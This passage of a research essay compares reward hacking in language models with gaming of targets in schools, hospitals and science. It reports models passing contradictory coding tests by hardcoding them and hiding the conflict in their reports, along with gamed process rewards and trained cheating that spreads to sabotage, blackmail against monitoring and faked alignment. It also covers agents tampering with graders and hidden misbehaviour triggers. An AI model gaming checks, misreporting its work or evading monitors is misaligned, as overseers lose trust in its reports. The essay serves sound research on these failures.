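When answering as themselves, the seven models chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas. When answering as if they had human impulses, they chose it 64 times, and nearly all of those answers came from DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-5.6 never chose it and gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals under the human framing, but it cheated in 86 per cent of the coding attempts. Gemini chose the shortcut twice in 200 dilemmas and cheated every time in the coding tasks. Across all the models and levels of pressure,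 stated willingness was almost unrelated to cheating, with a correlation of 0.08.

That correlation is imprecise because it rests on seven models, and the dilemmas were about different work. A model might also regard skipping a test as wrong and fitting a program to a test as normal. Still, an evaluator who relied on the dilemmas would have judged GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models equally trustworthy.

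In 97 per cent of the 467 cheating attempts, both judges found that the model had recognised the contradiction between the test and the specification in its written reasoning, so ignorance of the conflict doesn't explain the cheating. In 34 per cent, the model called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Both figures may be too low, since GPT-5.6 and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning.

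### What clearer instructions change

The instructions in these tasks conflicted. A program could follow the specification or pass every test, but not both, so the model had to guess which mattered more to the user. If the user cared more about the tests, a model that wrote a program to pass them was serving the user and hardly gaming.

Ozer and Nti checked this after a colleague reviewed their design. They kept the instruction that all tests must pass for the task to be accepted, but added what they describe as one sentence, stating that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. All seven models then repeated the tasks, with and without a history of failure, and none cheated in 280 attempts. In the matching attempts without the addition, the five models that had cheated did so 88 per cent of the time.

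Much of the original cheating therefore came from how the models resolved an ambiguous instruction, and all of them could resolve it honestly when told how. The 86 per cent cheating rate is therefore not a measure of dishonesty. But ambiguity is a weaker excuse for failing to disclose it. An employee who chose between two conflicting instructions in good faith would normally mention the conflict, as Kimi usually did. In 34 per cent of the cheating attempts, the model recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but its report either omitted it or implied that the program followed the specification.

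Besides setting a priority, the addition told the model not to fit its program to the faulty test, to leave that test failing and to explain why. It also said that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. The experiment can't show which part of the addition ended the cheating. The addition's success may also depend on the tasks being small.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) introduced the design in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in two existing collections of programming problems. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained problems, while in SWE-bench models must fix faults in real software projects with many files. The researchers tried prompts of varying strictness. In the strictest, they told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and explain the flaw, rather than adapt its code to pass.

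On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3 from more than 85 to 33 per cent. On the SWE-bench version, which uses larger projects, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. Clear instructions were much less effective there, at least for models from 2025. The later Claude models' clean record could reflect better training or easier tasks.

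When Zhong and colleagues let models end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for human attention, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have depended on having to keep submitting solutions. A person who is allowed to hand a broken task back to her employer also has less reason to fake the result.

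All these experiments tested finished models. They can show that one model cheats less than another under a given prompt, but not whether human writing, safety training or the reward caused the difference. None of them varied the amount of reward training, which would be necessary to test the argument about optimization strength.

### Whether a learned disposition survives

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use a mathematical model to study how later training weakens a rule of conduct. Their learner counts how often its environment has rewarded finishing the task and how often it has rewarded following the rule. When the two conflict, the learner chooses each in proportion to its count.

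Suppose 90 of the learner's first 100 experiences rewarded the rule and 10 rewarded the task, so it breaks the rule 10 per cent of the time. It then enters training that rewards only the task. After 20 rounds, 90 experiences have rewarded the rule and 30 the task, and it breaks the rule 25 per cent of the time. After 80 rounds, it breaks the rule half the time. With ten times as much early experience, it would take 800 rounds to reach that point. The protection from early training therefore grows in proportion to the amount of it, but violations become more common long before they reach half. If the learner remembers only its latest 100 experiences, 100 rounds erase any amount of earlier training.

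Brennan and colleagues tested related ideas on small neural networks and found that both the training target and the memory of earlier experience affected the results. They didn't test language models.

Experiments on language models suggest that a small amount of training can outweigh a large amount of earlier instruction to the contrary. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional dispatcher of trading ships. One version of the documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximized profit. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was always the most profitable one. The researchers then gave them cases where the charter and profit conflicted.

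After training on 190 million tokens (pieces of text) about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model, followed it in 90 per cent of these cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of the job examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure dropped to 13 per cent. In a model trained on documents about profit, making 2 per cent of the examples favour the charter cut profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent. Varying the quantity of documents changed behaviour much less than varying the examples, contrary to what the counting model would predict.

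The contrary examples also changed how the model responded to cost. Without them, it followed the charter even as the permitted option became more expensive, much as people in the die game stayed about as honest when prizes grew. With them, it broke the charter more often as the cost rose, but in conversation it still recalled the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. This gap between what the model said and what it did resembles the one in the coding tasks, but here the researchers know the cause.

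Besides having models imitate examples, Baines and colleagues tried reward training on another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using tasks where the charter and profit again agreed. When the model learned from examples, reading about the charter raised the rate at which it followed the charter by 34 per cent over a comparison model. When it learned from rewards without writing out its reasoning, the difference was only 8 per cent, although following the charter would have earned every reward. When the model did write out its reasoning, the text often discussed the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting them word for word, but the model still picked the profitable option.

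A fictional shipping charter is a weak stand-in for honesty, because honesty appears throughout the human writing that models learn from and developers reinforce it in many other ways. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of the leading companies. They found that documents worked better alongside examples of every rule the model was supposed to follow, so the results are more worrying for a disposition that developers only describe in documents than for one they also train directly.

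### How rewarded cheating spreads

Training a model to cheat on tests can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with exploitable scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to exploit the scoring also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims, although the reward covered only the programming tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

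Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Their prompts hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then measured misconduct in other settings. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for a financial offence.

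Models that learned to cheat without permission behaved worse in these settings than models trained on problems without loopholes. Models that learned the same cheating with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Permission therefore protected against wider misconduct, but the models still cheated, so it doesn't make the gamed score more trustworthy.

One explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad conduct. If a model learns to cheat where cheating is wrong, training may therefore strengthen other traits of a dishonest character too. This need not happen when the setting permits the same action, because a well-behaved character could also take it.

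Before reward training, Jose and Stastny tried to break the link by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as useful to developers. The model then described cheating favourably and defended that view when challenged. But when reward training taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on these documents. The association it had learned from ordinary human writing apparently survived 200 million tokens of contrary text. This is some reason to think dispositions learned from human writing are harder to dislodge than the shipping charter was, although this particular association did harm.

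The evidence on permission is mixed. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks. They report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from permission in the models that group tested. Misconduct may also stay hidden until something in a prompt resembles the training.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this hidden misconduct in models that learned by imitation. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to refer to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In other experiments, models trained with permission to misbehave seemed safe in ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the permission in form,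 even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own responses, as reward training does, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

These results bear on an argument that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that training a model on rewards doesn't necessarily make it want reward the way an employee might want a bonus, though people often assume it does. The training procedure uses reward to determine which of the model's internal processes to strengthen. If a model gets rewards by working through arithmetic problems carefully, training strengthens whatever produced the careful work, even if the model has no concept of reward.

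On this view, a trained model could know about a trick and leave it alone, because training strengthened its processes for doing arithmetic. The inoculation experiments support part of the argument. Models with permission to cheat and models without it were rewarded for the same cheating, and both ended up cheating nearly every time. They behaved differently elsewhere, so the reward alone did not determine what they learned.

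But a model can game a score without wanting a high one. In the arithmetic game described earlier, some models came to cheat on most problems because training strengthened whatever led them to change the target. Even if Turner's argument is right, a model may still use a trick that training has already rewarded. The argument only gives us reason to doubt that the model will search for every other way to raise its score.

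The argument also leaves open the possibility that some models will come to pursue the score. Baines and colleagues describe a model that Qi and colleagues (2026) trained to seek reward, which took destructive actions to get it but seemed normal in conversation. Models have also shown signs of attending to scoring outside such demonstrations. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Brennan and colleagues report that an independent investigation found much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system instead of solving the assigned tasks. The investigators also found refusals and restraint. Brennan and colleagues point out that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behaviour.

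A model that has only learned particular tricks should game less when developers remove those tricks, while a model that pursues the score should look for new ones. The coding experiments can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because a habit of making tests pass and an effort to satisfy the grader can produce the same program. Either way, the fourth premise is too strong. Some trained models leave obvious tricks unused, but developers can't count on them to keep doing so once further training rewards the tricks.

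## Gaming by people in institutions with high stakes and selection

Volunteers in short, low-stakes experiments are arguably the wrong people to compare with a model in training. Schools, hospitals and universities score the same people for years, with jobs and reputations at stake. Staff copy colleagues who score well, and managers promote those colleagues. Such an institution might optimize a score very strongly even if everyone in it disliked lying as much as the die players did.

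If the critic is right, models differ from volunteers mainly because training optimizes harder. The objection rests on two claims that need separate evidence: people game more when the stakes are high, and institutions can select for gaming even if nobody in them responds to the stakes.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (*Rotten Apples*, 2003) looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on their pupils' behalf, for example by changing answers after a test. Pupils sat a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics every May. Jacob and Levitt had each pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, which gave them more than 40,000 classroom-years (one class in one year).

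This kind of cheating leaves two traces. The class's marks jump one year and fall back the next, because the pupils haven't learned what the marks suggest. The answer sheets also look odd, for instance because half the class gives the same run of correct answers to the hardest questions. To measure the jump and fall, Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against all other classes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

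(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores about 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.5. The answer-sheet score combines four measures of how unlikely the pattern of answers was.

An excellent teacher or luck can produce either sign, so the method relies on how often the two occur together. Among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, how suspicious the answers were was only slightly related to whether marks jumped and then fell. The jump and fall was much more common among the most suspicious classes, and Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating. They estimate that between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year, depending on the thresholds they set.

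The true rate is probably higher. When the researchers tested their method by altering answer sheets themselves, it caught fewer than 60 per cent of the classes in which they had corrected six answers for half the pupils. Their estimate also leaves out teachers who filled in blank answers at random, a practice that seemed common.

In 2002 the school system had over 100 classes retested under supervision, a few weeks after the exam. The classes that the method had flagged as most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain shrank to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer sheets had gained 20.6 points in reading, and they kept the full gain on the retest.

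The retest also helps separate the amount of gaming from the harm it did. The pupils whose marks were most likely inflated by cheating made slightly less real progress than the city average in reading and slightly more in mathematics. Cheating made their marks useless as a measure of what they had learned, but there is no sign that they learned less than other pupils.

Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how children were doing. The city then raised the stakes by putting a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. It could replace the staff if the school didn't improve. It also required pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Among classes whose earlier marks were one standard deviation below average, the two policies increased cheating on any given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points,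 which is large compared with the average rate of 1.1 per cent. Cheating did not increase in classes with average or better marks, which had less at stake.

Even these stakes were fairly mild. During the period, the city didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation, and teachers lost no pay when a pupil was held back. Some teachers elsewhere had more at stake. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions merit pay of up to $25,000 in California.

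Die players hardly lied more when the prize rose from a few cents to $50, yet Chicago teachers, surprisingly, responded to a modest threat. A threat to one's school may matter more than a prize, and teachers may also tell themselves that they are saving a child from repeating a year. The answer sheets can't show their reasons, but they do show that opportunity mattered. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat, and cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes with two grades, which took two different tests.

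The evidence that cheating spread is weaker. If a class had cheated in a subject, the next year's class in the same room was 9.6 percentage points more likely to cheat in that subject. Cheating also clustered within schools. Teachers may have copied one another, but a principal who altered several classes' sheets would produce the same pattern, and the data didn't identify individual teachers. Since the city hadn't replaced any elementary school's staff, the rise after 1996 probably came mostly from people responding to a threat rather than from selection.

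### Targets in the English health service

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined a harsher system. From 2001, the government published a yearly star rating for each trust in England's National Health Service. Trusts run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, with most emphasis on a few. Managers of trusts that did badly risked being publicly shamed and fired.

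Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting over a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where governments did not use star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of waiting patients had waited that long.

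Some of this improvement was false. In 2004–05, official figures put 96 per cent of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the gap is wide. Still, the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter.

Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of these trusts had "corrected" some of their response times. Graphs of those trusts' times showed a spike just inside the limit, where accurate records would show a gradual decline.

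Other gaming harmed patients. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The reported waiting time may have been accurate, but the hospital had moved effort away from work that nobody counted, like the hypothetical writer who swapped research for presentation.

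In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organizations gamed their targets. Nobody systematically audited the organizations' figures, and Bevan and Hood suggest that a government pleased with its results had little reason to check. They believe the ratings led some honest managers to start gaming, because those managers saw that reporting truthfully put them at a disadvantage. They compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require audits from before and after the ratings began.

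### Selection without intent

In Chicago and in some of the trusts, someone deliberately changed a number. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that an institution can corrupt its work without anyone doing so deliberately. They apply Darwin's conditions for natural selection to science. Research methods vary between laboratories. This variation affects careers, because universities hire and promote people who publish a lot. The methods are also partly inherited, because students learn them from their supervisors and copy successful researchers.

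Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of competing laboratories whose members never cheat. The laboratories tested new ideas or repeated published studies, and those that published more passed on their methods more often. Over time, methods got worse and a growing share of published findings was false. Repeating earlier studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every laboratory tests 100 ideas, 10 of which are true, and publishes only the ones it confirms. All laboratories confirm 8 of the true ideas, but careful ones also wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false ideas, and careless ones 15 per cent. A careful laboratory then publishes 12.5 papers on average, 36 per cent of them false, while a careless one publishes 21.5, 63 per cent of them false. If 1 per cent of laboratories are careless at first, and each trains new laboratories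 in proportion to its papers, about 70 per cent are careless after ten generations, even though the careful scientists have not become any less careful.

There is some evidence that real science meets these conditions. Evolutionary biologists hired by CNRS, the French national research agency, in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had published 22. Smaldino and McElreath reviewed the statistical power of studies in the behavioural sciences, which is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. They found that power had not improved in about 60 years, despite repeated and widely cited calls for larger studies.

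This fits the idea that selection cancels out good advice, but the model predicts that methods will get worse, and the review found only that they did not improve. Larger studies also cost more, which could keep them rare even without selection. Smaldino and McElreath call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive. The model is mainly useful for showing that honesty is not enough to prevent this kind of decline. A scientist who would never fake a result may still use a poor method that she learned from someone she admires.

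### Selection among people and updates to a model

Institutions and training both try many things, score them and keep more of what scored well, but they do each step differently.

| | People in an institution | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The habits and deliberate schemes of many separate people | Responses sampled from one policy |
| What keeps a successful trick | Memory, imitation, teaching, hiring and promotion | A change to the settings that produce all later responses |
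| Number of trials | Over 40,000 classroom-years in the Chicago data | About 59,000 responses per run in the research experiments on loopholes described earlier |
| Delay before success changes behaviour | A year between exams, and many years between academic generations | One training step |

People in institutions and models in training have a surprisingly similar number of trials, but how widely each result affects behavior matters more. If a Chicago teacher got away with altering answer sheets, she might do it again and a colleague might copy her, but teachers across the city would carry on as before. When a model is rewarded for a trick, the update changes the single policy that will produce every later response, including responses to other problems.

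Imitation also loses information. A colleague may hear about a trick but not how to do it, and a student may change a supervisor's method or drop it. If each academic generation in the laboratory example takes eight years, careless methods take 80 years to spread from 1 to 70 per cent of laboratories. Jose and Stastny's Llama models, with hints in their prompts, needed only 24 training steps.

People have one large advantage over training as optimizers because they can plan. A hospital manager can read the rules for a target, find their weaknesses and game the target at the first attempt, whereas training can reinforce a trick only after the model happens to try it. This helps explain how trusts found so many ways to game their targets within a few years, with only one rating a year to learn from. A model that reasons before it answers can also plan, so people's advantage may shrink.

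### Training compared with the human record

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the loopholes that models find during training with ones that people had already found. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed. The team removed the amendments and tested whether a model would find the same loopholes. Another 20 describe realistic but invented institutions with planted loopholes. The last 20 retell those cases in fantasy worlds, to remove details that might remind a model of real law.

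The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote plans for scoring well under each set of rules. Its prompt didn't ask it to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out the consequences from a fixed description of the simulated world and gave a score. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the system added a rule to close it, and later plans that broke the rule earned nothing. After ten rounds of six plans each, Gemini judged which of the original loopholes the plans had matched.

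Liu and colleagues tested three methods that involve no training, each with the same budget of 60 plans. Their version of best-of-n drew all 60 from the untrained model in one pass. Repeated prompting showed the untrained model the growing list of rules, and evolutionary search combined and altered the plans that scored well. The table gives the percentage of loopholes that each method matched.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fantasy |
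|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Training did best on the real regulations, but only by 7.5 percentage points, which is less than one more amendment for a regulation with ten later amendments. On the realistic planted loopholes, it beat best-of-n and roughly tied with evolutionary search. In the fantasy worlds, training did clearly worse than both. These results don't support a general claim that training finds more loopholes than search.

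They are also a weak test of strong optimization, because 60 plans per rule system is very little training. Another result suggests that more varied practice helps. When the team trained the model only on the real regulations and then tested it on the planted loopholes, its best saved version matched over 15 percentage points more of them than a model trained directly on those cases. That would beat every method in the table, but choosing the best of several versions makes the result look better than a typical one.

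The model may have recalled some loopholes instead of discovering them. Liu and colleagues collected the real cases from news reports, forums and policy documents, which language models also learn from. In the rules on drug patents, the trained model's plans led first to a fix that Congress had enacted in 2003, then to restrictions that the US Supreme Court had supported in 2013, and later to reforms that Congress has debated but not passed. A model that had learned from text about this history could produce the same sequence. Recall can't fully explain why training beat best-of-n, since both started with the same model, but training may have improved the model's recall. However, the untrained model matched at least as many loopholes in the fantasy worlds as in the real regulations, so it could find gaps without recalling a specific law.

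Using Gemini as both simulator and judge adds uncertainty. People checked 100 of its decisions on the real regulations and agreed with 93. In three of the seven errors, Gemini credited a plan that only did what the later amendment required. Reviewers also accepted about 90 per cent of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. These checks support the scoring but can't show that the plans would work in practice, where courts, competitors and journalists would react. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

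The most important result for the comparison with people is that the model matched over half of the historical loopholes before any training on rewards. So it had probably already learned from human writing many of the tricks that training could reinforce. The tricks that training added were mostly familiar too, since about 91 per cent of the trained model's plans matched a loophole that authorities had already closed.

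### Dissent, law and delay

The evidence suggests that selection in an institution and reward training are the same kind of process, but that training is much faster and keeps what works more reliably. This partly supports the critic. Much of the difference between laboratory volunteers and trained models comes from how strongly each is optimized, and people in institutions can also game their scores extensively.

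However, rewarding one teacher's cheating doesn't weaken another teacher's scruples. To spread the cheating, a school has to persuade, pressure or replace other teachers, who may refuse or complain. In a model, rewarding one cheat can weaken restraint across all its tasks. This may help explain why gaming in the Chicago schools and English trusts usually involved a minority, while some models in training came to cheat on most problems. But the cases differ in many other ways, and the field studies probably missed a lot of gaming.

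Institutions benefit from dissent because their members can report problems that the score doesn't show. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust that twice drew attention to its own poor transplant results and suspended the operations itself. They also cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors get a useful tip from a staff member on almost every visit. Models seem less reliable at reporting on themselves. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own plans, it recognized only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. It often refused when asked directly to find a loophole, but rarely when asked for a high score.

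Legal and disciplinary penalties don't depend on the score. After the retests in Chicago, the school system took action against some teachers, principals and other staff. Developers can add penalties to a reward, but the penalties then become part of the score that training optimizes. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their simulated regulations by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. A plan's reward depended on how it compared with other plans, so a heavier penalty mattered only if it changed how the plans ranked.

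Slow feedback gives people time to notice a trick before it spreads. A hospital that gamed its rating had to wait a year for the next one, and patients, inspectors and reporters could investigate in the meantime. But delay also lets harm build up, as it did for the eye patients, and it helps only if somebody checks. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers repeat less than 1 per cent of psychology studies.

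Developers can copy some of these protections by pausing a run, testing the model with a measure that training didn't use, or having people inspect its work. Bevan and Hood recommend something similar for hospitals, including random visits and some uncertainty about exactly what evaluators will measure. But a developer who wants the equivalent of a dissenting colleague needs a reviewer that isn't trained on the same reward.

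## Which findings about people carry over to trained models

Colleagues, inspectors and slow feedback restrain gaming in institutions, and training has no built-in equivalent. Some findings about people may still hold for models, if they never depended on anything peculiar to people. Whether a finding carries over depends on why it holds for people:

- If it follows from what the evaluator can observe and reward, it carries over, because training responds to the same things.
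- If it rests on human attention, human memory or the moral cost of cheating, it fails as a prediction about models.
- If it rests on a disposition that some models have and others lack, it stays open until someone tests the model in question.

A finding that carries over to trained models predicts which way their behaviour will change, but not by how much. If a finding doesn't carry over, models may still behave the same way as people for some other reason, but the human experiments aren't evidence that they will.

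### Process feedback for choosing among answers

Having to explain a decision made people use more of the information in front of them, but often didn't improve their overall accuracy. The usual explanation is that people who expect questions look harder at the evidence. A benefit that comes from closer attention doesn't carry over to trained models. Process rewards could still help models if a scorer can spot a bad step in a solution whose final answer happens to be right.

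Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, looked for this benefit in school arithmetic. They trained one version of their model to imitate people's worked solutions and rewarded another only for correct final answers. Each version made 96 attempts per problem and gave its most common answer. Their error rates were similar, at 22.3 per cent for the version trained on worked solutions and 23.5 per cent for the version rewarded for answers. But among their correct answers, 11.4 per cent of the first version's contained at least one faulty step, compared with 19.8 per cent of the second's. In one problem, about how many face masks someone uses in two days, a model wrote that there are two days in a day and still reached the correct answer of 12.

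This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only one of the models had been trained to copy human reasoning. Uesato and colleagues also trained that model further with three different rewards. In each case, they then used a reward model to choose among 96 attempts.

| Reward in further training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
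| Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Reward model trained on people's labels for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The differences in faulty steps are much smaller than the disagreement between raters, so rewarding the process had no visible advantage in this experiment. One reason may be that the reward model trained on final answers had learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched people's labels for the steps 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They expect less overlap outside mathematics, where a bad process can produce a good score. For example, a model may raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

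Process feedback may also have an advantage that doesn't depend on spotting errors. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction could gain by steering people towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead score each action on its merits, a later change in their wishes doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. This argument depends only on what the evaluator rewards, so it would apply to both people and models. The arithmetic problems couldn't test it, though.

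Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer benefit on harder problems. They trained a process reward model on 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used it to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. It also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions.

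The paper's summary describes this as training models to solve problems, which is easy to misread. Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train the scorer, and deliberately did not use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions is strong selection, about 6.5 nats by the standard formula, but all the candidates came from a model that had never adapted to the scorer.

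### Process rewards in training

Results change when training optimizes the same kind of score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, using only the scores of a process reward model, once with a model called Skywork and once with one from the Qwen family. With Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 out of 1, while accuracy never exceeded about 4 per cent. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to respond with one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen's reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and that sentence contains no mistake.

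To see what Skywork was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model solve new problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43 per cent of the gain came from wording. The other 57 per cent survived rewording, but accuracy was too low for most of it to have come from better mathematics.

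In an earlier test on a larger Skywork model, rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average. A developer who checked the reward model this way would have concluded that style didn't matter. The difference in model size may explain part of the gap between the two tests, but the result fits the idea that optimization finds errors that rarely matter in ordinary text.

The problems were also very hard for such a small model, and the reward gave no credit for a correct answer. Training therefore had few honest solutions to reinforce.

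Models game a reward differently depending on how it combines the scores for separate steps. Suppose a solution has four steps, one of them wrong, and a scorer gives each correct step 1 and the wrong one 0. If the reward is the average, the solution gets 0.75, and adding six trivial but correct steps raises that to 0.9 without fixing the mistake. If the reward is instead the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, longer solutions tend to score lower. Ten steps that are each 95 per cent likely to be correct score 0.60, while a single such step scores 0.95.

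Researchers have seen models both add steps and drop them during training. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that solutions kept gaining steps when the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward. Under another method, which divided the step rewards by the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), models trained on a conventional process reward model eventually wrote empty or nonsensical responses. Using a reward model built without labelled steps delayed gaming substantially, but the model being trained eventually wrote one step and stopped.

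Gaming can also grow out of habits that are useful at first. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. One version was rewarded only for the finished edit. Another also received a process reward for each turn from a second model that judged its actions. The process reward encouraged the model to look at the footage and check its own work. But after 30 of the 50 training updates, the process reward kept rising while the reward for finished edits fell.

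By the end, the model with process rewards made 166 tool calls per task and ran out of budget in 44 per cent of its attempts. The outcome-only model made 52 calls per task and ran out in 0.3 per cent. People who had to explain themselves also gathered more information than they needed, but they were preparing for an interview, whereas this model was rewarded for gathering information.

Despite the extra activity, the model scored 0.334 overall, up from 0.284 before training, but outcome-only training reached 0.413. Gaming used up a good deal of the model's effort, and the harm was that the model missed most of the improvement that the simpler reward produced.

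Developers face a similar problem when they penalise a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning, because training can produce reasoning that looks acceptable rather than better behaviour.

### Repairs to process rewards

Zhao and colleagues got better results when they reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The overall score rose to 0.447, the highest of all their methods. Most of the advantage over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, the longest task, where the model adds sound and transitions. It scored 0.293 on that task, compared with 0.201 with outcome-only training. The two methods scored about the same on the other three tasks.

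The researchers chose when to phase out the process reward after seeing where the earlier run went wrong, so a developer with a new task would need a trial run first. The score on Fine Cut came entirely from the same judge model that provided the reward in training, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences.

Another option is to choose training examples by their process scores instead of adding the scores to the reward. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged that 26 per cent of one model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the correct answers with the worst process scores removed 66 per cent of the flawed ones, but discarding half at random would have removed about 50 per cent. The selection reduced the flawed share of correct answers from 26 to 18 per cent.

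*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested a reward based on a separate marking scheme for each problem. Training on this reward produced more accurate models than outcome-only training on four mathematics benchmarks, and it cut "miracle steps", where a solution leaps to the correct answer without justification, by 71 per cent. It may have helped because a marking scheme written for one problem is harder to satisfy with generally impressive text.

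Some fixes close only the latest loophole. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the reviewers' points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked at first, but then the model began repeating critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition first.

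Rewarding both process and outcome may also help. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a very small model trained this way produced coherent reasoning and strong results. Process-only and outcome-only training ended about 10 percentage points apart, but that is a difference of only four or five answers on 45 problems, and each figure comes from a single training run.

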